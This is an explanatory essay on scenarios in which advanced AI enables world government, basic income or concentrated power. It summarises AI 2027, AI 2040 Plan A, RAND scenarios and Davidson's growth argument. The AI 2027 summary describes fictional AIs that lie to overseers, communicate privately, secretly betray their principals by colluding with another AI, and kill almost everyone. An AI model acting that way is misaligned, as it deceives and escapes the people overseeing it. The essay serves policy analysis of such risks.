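# World government, basic income and concentrated power after advanced AI

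## What are these scenarios, and what do they assume?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked what would happen to government and household incomes if machines did nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. In one group of scenarios, a single state or coalition, usually led by the United States, gets so far ahead in AI that it can set the terms for every other country. People who no longer earn wages live on regular payments from whoever owns or taxes the machines. Published scenarios such as AI 2027 and AI 2040 describe futures of this general kind, and economists, military analysts and political theorists have studied parts of them separately.

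The ideas of world government and income without work are both older than AI. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) counted the League of Nations and the United Nations as the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, and noted that each grew out of a world war. Proposals to pay people an income without requiring work go back further still. AI adds a mechanism that might bring both about together, and much of the literature assumes that mechanism. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) describe cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, and economic growth rates that rise by several orders of magnitude. They ask the reader to assume all of this, and do not claim to offer sufficient evidence for it.

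### The technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do, and do them more cheaply. Some writers use a weaker definition. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, written by Mitre and Predd for RAND, an American policy research institute, requires only human-level or better cognition across a wide variety of tasks. The cost condition matters for wages because a machine that can do an accountant's job but costs ten times an accountant's salary would put few accountants out of work.

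Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in every field that matters. The usual account of how AGI might lead to it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and each improved generation does the next round of research faster.

A trained AI model consists of numbers, called model weights, and whoever has them can run the model. A thief could copy a file of weights that a company spent billions to produce. Compute, the hardware and processing power for training and running AI, is much harder to steal, and a country with the weights but few chips could run only a few copies. Developers also have to solve alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals intended by its principals (the developers and others it acts for). Even a perfectly aligned system could serve a dictator, if the dictator were its principal.

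### When a lead becomes decisive

Technological leads tend to shrink because inventions spread through trade, copying, espionage and publication, a process economists call technological diffusion. The scenarios depend on a lead that lasts despite diffusion.

Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a self-described work in progress from the research organisation Forethought, includes what its author calls a speculative list of things a project with that advantage might do: automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

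In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) defined a slower-moving counterpart, in which better AI, wider use of it and reinvested profits reinforce one another, so that the gap between leader and follower widens instead of fading. Sytsma found that an intelligence explosion would be enough to produce this advantage, but that his model could also produce it without one. He also found conditions under which the follower catches up.

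### Hegemony, world government and rule in fact

Suppose a leading power wants every country to stop training AI models above a certain size. Under hegemony, one state dominates others that remain formally sovereign, so the leading power gets a smaller country to comply by threatening to withhold chips or military protection. The smaller country keeps its courts and army, and it could have refused if it had been willing to lose the chips or protection.

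A formal world government would have legal authority over all states, courts to interpret its rules, and some force to carry them out. A country that disliked a rule could at least argue about what the law allows.

An AI project that ruled in practice would detect the forbidden training run and shut it down, without needing the threat or the law. No treaty would have given it the right to do so, and the closest thing it had to a constitution would be its governing board's instructions to the AI.

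World government, in the broad sense of an authority that can make and enforce binding decisions on all states, includes both the legal body and the AI project. It helps to distinguish them because different evidence applies to each. The weakness of the United Nations is a reason to doubt that states will agree to a formal world government, but it is little evidence against a project that would proceed without their agreement. American military bases around the world show that hegemony is possible, but they show very little about either kind of world government.

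Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI could become the world's de facto ruler. The project must decide whom or what the system obeys, and the obvious choice is its own board. If a large enough intelligence explosion follows, the project soon has superintelligence and, unless others check it quickly, a decisive strategic advantage. It can then decide what happens to everyone, including whether to give power back. A private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its home government starts with far more force and can take it over. The argument is coherent, but it depends almost entirely on the size and speed of the explosion, which the note's author does not claim to know.

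Bostrom's word "singleton" is wider than any of these terms. It means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to stop any threat to its supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise went unnoticed. A dominant state does not qualify while other states can still threaten its supremacy. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to nation states and beyond. That trend could stop short of a single agency, and it doesn't show when a singleton would form.

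### The five conditions

The scenarios depend on a chain of conditions, and each can fail.

1. Someone leads in AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, said at the end of November 2026 that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind, as Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported.
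2. The lead becomes decisive. Diffusion could prevent this, and so could physical limits on how fast the leader can turn better AI into factories or weapons.
3. The holder uses it. A project could publish its model weights instead, and rivals might force it to share them by threatening war or by withholding parts that chip-makers need.
4. Some person or institution controls the holder. This could be an elected government, a board or one chief executive. If alignment has failed, no human being is in control.
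5. The gains reach people in some way. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual without a means test or a work requirement. A citizen's dividend is a payment to every citizen from the returns on publicly owned or taxed assets, and its size moves with those returns. The holder could also keep nearly everything.

Mistakes with the fourth condition might be permanent because of lock-in, which is when institutions or values become very hard to change for a very long time. Bostrom suggested that a singleton with good enough surveillance might never face a successful internal challenge. Whoever controlled it at the start could then decide who gets paid, and how much, for generations.

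A scenario that needs several conditions to hold can be doubtful even when each condition looks likely. The table illustrates this with invented figures for one outcome, in which a US-led project dominates the world, answers to an elected government and provides an income to people without wages.

| Condition | Judged on its own | If AI progress is explosive | If AI progress is gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
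| A US-led project leads | 80% | 95% | 65% |
| Its lead becomes decisive | 70% | 95% | 45% |
| It uses the lead to set terms for others | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| An elected government keeps control of it | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| People without wages receive an income | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| All five | 22% | 37% | 10% |

Multiplying the probabilities in the first column gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.22. Each of the five conditions looked more likely than not, but the chance that all five hold is only about one in five. The remaining 78% includes worlds in which the project dominates and answers to nobody, so it is not the probability of business as usual.

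Multiplying the probabilities is correct only when each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. Judging each step on its own will give the wrong answer, because the steps share causes. Forethought points out that an intelligence explosion that is faster, lasts longer or depends less on outsiders makes the leading project more powerful relative to everyone else. It therefore affects whether the leader stays ahead, whether the lead becomes decisive and whether anyone has time to object.

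The two right-hand columns show the effect. The example assumes that explosive and gradual progress are equally likely, so the first column is the average of the other two, and that the steps are independent once the kind of progress is fixed. The first three conditions in the first column give a 39% chance that the project comes to dominate. Working through the two kinds of progress separately gives 81% for explosive progress and 15% for gradual progress, which average to 48%. The chance of the benign ending rises only from 22% to 23%, because in this example faster progress also weakens the elected government's hold. But the chance that the project dominates without that government in control rises from 8% to 15%. Other invented figures would give different totals, but a common cause can leave the main estimate almost unchanged while nearly doubling the chance of something much worse.

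### AI in late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article). That leaves the model short of AGI, but Claude does a large part of the company's research. Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found that Claude did not work with full autonomy in any area it measured. These figures come from the company's internal records.

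Staff of METR, an outside non-profit evaluator, then spent about eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a result quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their best guess for the overall speed-up was a factor of two, within a range of 1.3 to 3, and they attributed about 80% of it to AI, as Rodriguez explained in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

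Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to score. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say by how much, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

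Anthropic's position changed within three months. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches double its earlier pace, with two years' worth made in one year, and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. In August the company estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, and that it has not published enough of its forecasts for others to assess them.

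In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation could put us less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human help. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

The chain of conditions depends a good deal on whether rivals are speeding up too. Suppose a competitor is half a year behind. If the leader makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace over the next twelve months and the competitor makes one, the gap grows to a year and a half's worth. If both double their pace, the gap stays at half a year's worth. METR examined only Anthropic, so its findings are evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but not that one company or country is pulling away.

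Faster AI research also need not lead to faster economic growth, and many economists expect no large acceleration of growth from AI. A common reason is that output is limited by whatever remains slow, such as construction, energy supply or work that still needs a person. Something similar may be happening at Anthropic. In informal polls and interviews, employees using its most capable internal model guessed that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, while the company's measured progress roughly doubled. Such self-reports are weak evidence, however, and The Indian Express quotes METR as saying it has seen no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in AI capabilities. Sytsma assumes that AGI can substitute perfectly for human labour and that its owners can deploy it reliably. Economists who reject those assumptions have reason to expect much less from a lead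 in AI.

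## What do the published scenarios describe?

The most detailed scenarios come from the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast with two endings, one of which is a world government controlled by the United States. In July 2026 the organisation published a follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States gives up its chance of dominance and agrees with China to slow down AI development. Analysts at RAND have sketched eight shorter scenarios, which differ in who develops AGI and which countries gain from it.

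### A world government under American control

Both endings of *AI 2027* follow from the same situation. By autumn 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has automated most of its own research, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is close behind. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, and the Oversight Committee that supervises the company must decide whether to keep using it.

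In the racing ending, the company continues developing its AI. By 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems have negotiated a peace deal that both governments trust. A joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces both systems and pursues goals that neither country chose. Most people collect an "incredibly luxurious" basic income, but humans are no longer in charge. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

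In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess. Researchers cut the private channel that copies of Agent-4 used to communicate, question the copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. They shut the model down and train a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent.

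In November 2027, the President merges the American AGI projects to make up lost ground. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct private industry for national defence, and the President uses it to close the projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing hardware to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, giving it a fivefold advantage over DeepCent. The other companies' leaders don't sue, because they get places in the merged project.

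An enlarged Oversight Committee now controls the AI. Its members are five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave. Each member can read the logs of the others' conversations with the AI, so nobody can use it to plot against the rest. In the 2028 campaign, the Vice President tells voters only that the committee consists of national security experts and technocrats.

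China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war to get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but they agree on nothing because neither government trusts the other to comply. In February 2028 the President decides to race for victory. Both countries open special economic zones in which AI directs robot factories, and by April OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4.

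In July 2028, the AI systems strike the decisive bargain. DeepCent's hasty alignment method has failed, and its newest model, DeepCent-2, does not care about China. It secretly offers to betray China in a deal with Safer-4. Because Safer-4 has the stronger side behind it, it gets the rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. For a few per cent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government. The two systems write a public peace treaty as cover, then design a joint AI to enforce the real agreement, on chips that can run nothing else. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the peace treaty.

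Basic income spreads during this period. Congress sends a few one-off payments to displaced workers in late 2027, in May 2028 both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job, and by 2029 many people live on a generous one. Basic income and foreign aid end poverty even in developing countries. Governments will soon get almost all their revenue from taxing the AI companies, or perhaps from owning them. Inequality still grows enormously, and even the richest investors rank below the small group that controls the AI.

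In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, pro-democracy protests break out in China around 2030. The Chinese government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup, aided by drones, leads to elections. Similar events follow elsewhere. Countries then join a federal world government that has United Nations branding but is under "obvious US control". The scenario describes this government in one sentence and doesn't mention its courts, voting rules or army.

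In this story, the US comes to dominate largely because its AI is aligned with its developers and China's is not. Safer-4 has more compute, which puts it in a stronger position, but it can take over China easily because DeepCent-2 betrays its principals. If Beijing had also spent those months on alignment, both countries might have had a loyal superintelligence. If OpenBrain's alignment work had failed too, the outcome would look much more like the racing ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their technical assumptions optimistic, and they don't endorse many of their characters' decisions.

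They also leave open who rules in the end. They argue in an appendix that the Oversight Committee cannot hold all the hard power indefinitely while democratic politics continues. They think its members must either give up control of the AI to elected institutions or use it to end democracy, and consider both outcomes plausible. Even the more hopeful ending could therefore leave a small group in permanent control.

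### A slowdown agreed with China

The launch post for *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal between Washington and Beijing delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives a long, sympathetic account of the deal. The blogger who wrote it also co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to *AI 2040*.

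Daniel Kokotajlo described the alternatives that month in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under Plan D, a president who takes office after the 2028 election could let the companies race. Under Plan C, the president could use the American lead of a few months to work on safety while still trying to win. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI. Plan S shuts down development. Under Plan A, the United States and China keep developing AI but stop each other from letting it improve itself explosively.

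The deal has to work even though each government expects the other to cheat. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two countries can station inspectors there and allow sales only to licensed customers. They find existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city, then move the chips to sites that the other side can inspect. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

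The other 1.5% sets a time limit. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that a country training AI on hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Treaties also weaken over time, and better technology will eventually let people train dangerous models on hardware that is easy to hide. The parties therefore try to finish the work within a decade or two.

They also need a way to stop a country that cheats from benefiting from the delay, since both would have far more compute when the deal broke down than when they signed it. Each could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres, or each could build its centres where the other can destroy them without attacking its homeland, with American centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo thinks other companies and countries would catch up with the leaders under these rules, because everyone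 would publish their research and nobody would race ahead. Plan A is designed to prevent the decisive lead that *AI 2027* depends on.

It has each country regulate its own companies and lets the countries check on one another, without creating a world regulator. Other states join as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", and get access to AI and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. For a country such as Brazil, this might feel much like hegemony, with two dominant powers instead of one.

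In the mid-2030s the parties pause AI development when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They keep it in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries monitor it, and set billions of copies to work on alignment. If the copies haven't solved alignment, the pause can continue.

Even during the slowdown, world output grows about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments cap growth at one doubling a year. Without a cap, a small difference in growth rates could upset the balance between the United States and China. If the American economy grew 150% a year and the Chinese economy 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would grow by a factor of (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰, or about nine, in ten years.

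Governments hold growth down with a cap-and-trade system that limits total compute and lets companies trade permits within that limit. Companies can use AI widely except in the riskiest areas, chiefly AI research, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. By 2033 the scenario has 60 million AI agents running nonstop at 20 times human speed, a figure that Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes. Together they do as much thinking as 1.2 billion people who never sleep. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work.

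The proceeds of the cap-and-trade system fund a Citizen's Dividend, which rises with the production of compute. Astral Codex Ten gives the amount as $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices, while Webull reports $1 million by 2035. An increase from $25,000 to $1.6 million is 64-fold, but under the cap the economy could grow at most fourfold in two years. The rest would have to come from the price adjustment or from a larger share of output going to the dividend. The commentator Buteau argues that the dividend also maintains political support for the plan, because voters would turn against the deal if a few firms kept the gains.

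Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AI systems are aligned, governments give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons. Elected and party leaders still make everyday policy, but the AI would refuse to help a president who attempted a coup. This arrangement closely resembles the unobtrusive machine that Bostrom counted as one kind of singleton. No single country takes over the world in this scenario, but the outcome depends on people having judged the systems' alignment correctly.

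The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours, and Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Together these imply about a 4–17% chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. In an explainer on the scenario, Timewell reports lower odds for Plan A, 3–15%, and gives Plan D, an unrestrained race, the highest odds, 25–50%. Kokotajlo expects that people will not solve alignment in time.

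### How the scenarios compare

The RAND scenarios cover a wider range of outcomes in much less detail. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues asked how AGI might change the world order. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can, according to the RAND newsletter that announced the study, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). Their definition is easier to meet than the one used here because it sets no condition on cost.

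The eight scenarios differ in how centralised AGI development is, and Geopolitic.ro (2025) highlights three of them. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and everyone else trails. The name recalls the 1990s, when no country could match American power after the Soviet collapse, so the scenario describes hegemony rather than world government. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", several actors are developing AGI until a large-scale malfunction leads the world to halt development.

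Plan A calls for AI to spread as it does in "Cold War 2", but predicts that inspections would prevent the rivalry. The table compares the scenarios. It gives no incomes for RAND's three because RAND studied relations between states, and the dangers listed for them are inferences from their set-ups.

| Scenario | Who rules | By what means | Who gets an income | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
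| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | A US-controlled world government, perhaps with the Oversight Committee behind it | Superintelligence, a secret bargain between AI systems and a coup in China | People in rich and poor countries, through basic income and foreign aid | The committee keeps power for good |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, racing ending | A misaligned AI | Control of the robot economy and influence over governments | Most people, until 2030 | The AI kills almost everyone |
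| AI Futures Project, Plan A | National governments, with the United States and China leading on AI rules | Inspection of chips and the threat to destroy data centres | Americans, through the Citizen's Dividend; other countries share in the wealth | The deal collapses, or alignment fails anyway |
| RAND, The New '90s | The United States, over states that remain sovereign | A lead from centralised development | – | Nobody can restrain Washington |
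| RAND, Cold War 2 | No single power | Decentralised development that strengthens China | – | An arms race or a war |
| RAND, The Corked Bottle | No single power | A worldwide halt after an AI malfunction | – | Someone restarts in secret |

The two endings of *AI 2027* concentrate power most. In both, AI systems decide the future of the world in a negotiation that at least one government does not understand. Nearly everyone receives an income in the slowdown ending, the racing ending and Plan A, but control of the AI differs completely among the three, so we can infer very little about who runs a future from the fact that it includes a basic income.

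### What a scenario can show

Writing a scenario is a good way to check whether a chain of events makes sense. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues put a committee in charge of superhuman AI in 2028, and then had to deal with an American election in which the committee's AI was the best campaign adviser in the world. In their scenario, the committee gives both major parties equal access to it. Readers may find this too hopeful, but the writers could have missed the problem altogether if they had written only that "America wins the race."

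Kokotajlo uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for testing a plan by writing a story in which it is carried out. A plan that fails even when its author controls the story is probably a bad plan. When a host on a Lawfare podcast joked about assuming that policies would come true, Kokotajlo answered that many ambitious plans prove unworkable once somebody thinks through what carrying them out would involve.

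A plan that succeeds on paper may still be very unlikely. *AI 2027* came from discarding many drafts until one seemed plausible, so its coherence isn't separate evidence that the judgement behind it was right. Adding detail also lowers the probability, as in the chain of five conditions. A 6–4 vote, a treacherous Chinese AI and a drone-assisted coup may make the story easier to imagine, but they must all happen for it to come true. The dates need caution too, because Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the story shows roughly their single most likely course and that their median date for AGI was somewhat later.

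Past accuracy gives *AI 2027* some credibility. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, also wrote a 2021 scenario that anticipated chatbots, American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster with AI's help in early 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic that autumn was a rough doubling. That is a broader measure, but the scenario had the general picture right. However, being right about research speed is weak evidence about how presidents and committees would behave with a superintelligence, and *AI 2027* describes its own forecast as much less grounded after 2026.

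Other organisations write several contrasting scenarios so that nobody mistakes one for a forecast. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five internally consistent futures. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, recommends testing policies against a range of futures to find ones that work across them. A policy can be worth having in several futures even if nobody knows how likely each one is. Technology for inspecting data centres, for instance, would be essential to Plan A and useful in "The Corked Bottle", where countries would want to know that nobody had restarted. It would matter less in "The New '90s" if the US government did not want to be inspected.

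### Would Washington follow Plan A?

Plan A makes one large assumption. Astral Codex Ten explains that in the story America "makes only good choices", while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when that benefits it. One commenter there called this so fantastic that smaller problems with the plan hardly matter, and asked who could make such a deal, given that it took a president like Nixon to open relations with China.

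The assumption is reasonable for testing whether the plan would work if a government tried it, but it makes the American decision the least convincing part of the scenario. China has a fairly clear motive to agree, because it is behind and the deal turns a likely defeat into a draw. The United States would be giving up a lead. In the short versions of Plans B, C and D, negotiations fail because Washington won't let China verify American compliance, which seems at least as believable as the success in Plan A.

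In the scenario, political will comes from voters and politicians learning to rely on AI forecasters with good records, which can show them convincingly where each policy leads. This could help in the 2030s, but the president has to make the deal first, probably before such forecasters have earned much trust. Kokotajlo has since told 80,000 Hours that the United States should instead regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese progress largely follows American progress. That removes the need for an early treaty, but Washington would have to slow down before it has any promise from Beijing.

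A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post raised a different problem, which is that the American government might take over the AI companies. The reader argues that the companies are unpopular, so a candidate who promised to seize them would win more support than rivals with milder proposals. The reader also sees a contradiction in the plan. The government would make a deal with China only if it believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to need one, and a government that believed this would be unlikely to leave superintelligence to private companies.

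Governments can control dangerous technology without owning the firms that make it, so the contradiction is weaker than it looks. Private companies built American nuclear missiles while Washington negotiated arms treaties with Moscow. But a government takeover of the companies remains quite possible, and *AI 2027*, by the same team, centres on a partial one. Kokotajlo objects to concentrated power in the hands of presidents as well as chief executives, which explains why he would not recommend nationalisation. His objection gives a president no reason to refrain from nationalising the companies, and a president who did so would control much of what Plan A is meant to distribute.

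## Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might come to dominate the others without a war or a treaty, just by growing faster than they do. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could end up producing more than 99% of world output. The leader could then gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the essay speculative, and he leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. Sytsma's RAND study of decisive economic advantage uses equations and simulations to examine some of the same questions.

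### Growth that speeds itself up

Countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years in recent history. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change, so an American economy eight times as large as the British one would still be eight times as large a century later.

AGI could change this because a country could then use its output to make more workers. A factory owner today can reinvest profits in machines, but still has to find people to run them. If AI and robots can do all the mental and physical work, the profits can pay for more AI and robots, whose output pays for more again. Davidson argues that this loop would make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. He illustrates it with a formula:

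Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is the elapsed time and k is a constant. Under this formula, an economy's growth rate is k times its current size, so bigger economies grow faster. The table shows two economies that start at sizes 8 and 1, with k = 0.01.

| Periods passed | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 89% |
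| 5 | 13.3 | 1.05 | 13 | 93% |
| 10 | 40 | 1.11 | 36 | 97% |
| 12 | 200 | 1.14 | 176 | 99.4% |

After 12.5 periods, the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible. The formula can only describe the time before physical limits slow growth.

Both economies follow the same curve, and the smaller one would reach size 8 after 87.5 periods. It always lags by the same amount of time, but as growth speeds up, that lag leaves it further behind in relative size. Davidson gives the example of a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's. At 3% growth a year, it is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

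The argument therefore depends on extremely fast growth. Doubling every two years means growing by about 41% a year. Davidson thinks economies at the limits of technology could double in weeks, far faster than most economists expect.

An earlier RAND model gives far lower figures. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a world where AI only assists people with one where AI agents can replace them entirely. Between 2025 and 2045, the economy with agents grew by an average of 4–6% a year, 3.8 percentage points faster than the other. At 5%, output doubles about every 14 years, so a 14-year lead would only make a country twice as rich as its rival. But in simulations where AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, the growth advantage reached 25 percentage points or more by 2045. The kind of growth Davidson describes may therefore require almost complete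 automation of research.

### Trade and the 50% threshold

The formula treats each country as a closed economy, but countries trade. If the United States produces 25% of world output and refuses to trade, the countries producing the other 75% can form a single trading bloc. The bloc is the larger economy, so it outgrows the United States. To outgrow everyone else, a country needs more than half of world output at the start.

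Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that threshold. He cites Britain as a precedent, because its share of world output rose eightfold, from 1% to 8%, between 1500 and 1900. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3. If that ratio rose eightfold, to 8 to 3, the United States would produce 73% of world output. The same calculation gives China 67%. But Britain is a weak precedent, because its rise took four centuries and left it far short of half. The comparison shows what share a country could reach if AI had a similar effect, but it gives little reason to expect that AI will.

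A coalition could start closer to the threshold. Davidson puts the United States at about 25% of world output, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%, for a total of 50.5%. The coalition would lose its majority if any member left, unless AI had already raised its share.

No country is self-sufficient. Chip-making depends on specialised steps in several countries, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about lithography machines before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson replies that a sudden end to trade would hurt everyone. If every country lost two-thirds of its output, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If it were growing fast enough, it might make up the loss within weeks. It could also threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or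 withdraw gradually so that its output never fell.

This reply assumes that both sides lose about the same proportion. Suppose the United States has 60 units of output and everyone else has 40. If both sides' output falls to a third, the United States has 20 and the others have 13.3. But if American output falls to a third while the others' falls only to a half, both sides have 20 and the United States no longer has a majority. A country that led in AI software but relied on foreign machines could easily lose the larger proportion. Its suppliers could also refuse its terms and wait a few months for the second-best AI company to make an offer.

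### Copying

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that technology spreads. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting existing technologies. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. A competitor can also pay to use a model and train its own on the answers, or buy a robot and take it apart.

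Selling AI abroad makes it harder for the leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson expects American AI to do the cognitive work after AGI, while most of the factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries. An American AI system might teach German workers to build advanced robots in an existing German factory. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany, so much of the new industry would be outside the United States. If several American companies compete to supply the AI, the German firm might also keep most of the profit.

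The American government could ban such deals, but the ban would cost its companies revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors. The country would be giving up income in the short run for a larger share of world output later. No single company has a reason to make that sacrifice, so the government would have to impose it on all of them. Davidson also thinks many Americans would object to excluding other democracies from trade for the sake of dominance. A small group that had taken power in a coup could override both the companies and the public.

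Technology might spread more slowly between countries if AI speeds up invention more than copying. Suppose AI lets the leading country do a decade's worth of engineering in a few months. If a follower's human engineers need a year to understand a new machine, they will finish long after it is obsolete. Replacing human researchers with AI would also leave fewer people who could leak secrets. But followers with good AI could copy faster too, so their copying speed depends partly on how far they lag behind in AI.

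Davidson thinks the most likely way to block the spread of technology is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips. Such a coalition might share technology among its members and still outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc if it led in AI. Controls on chips are easier to enforce than controls on ideas, but they don't stop published research from spreading, and a company that can't buy the best chips has a strong reason to use its existing chips more efficiently.

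### Would the winners split again?

The last objection is that a winning coalition could itself split. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of output. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could form a smaller bloc and outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson offers four replies. The members may accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They may share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group could use to justify another split. AI may let them make binding promises to stay together. Or the winner may be one country, whose government can stop any part of it from breaking away. He finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing.

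The reply based on ideology looks doubtful for the coalition Davidson has in mind. On his figures, the United States would produce 49.5% of the coalition's output (25 of its 50.5 percentage points of world output), and a lead in AI would take that share over half. America's allies would be helping to create a group in which America could later outgrow them. They might still prefer that to an authoritarian bloc, but they would have good reason to ask for the binding promises first.

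### Resources in space

A country could also grow by taking resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all others combined.

Davidson doubts that this would make one country dominant. If the United States had 60% of world output, it might be able to claim only about 60% of the solar system, especially if others realised that losing the race would leave them powerless. It would get more only if arriving first brought a large advantage, or if other countries believed its promise to respect their sovereignty.

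However, space could allow a country to lock in an existing lead. Suppose a country reaches 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Once it hits the limits of what technology can do, other countries gradually catch up. If it has claimed 90% of the solar system by then, it keeps its lead even after everyone has the same technology, provided its ownership of those resources remains secure.

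### A single company

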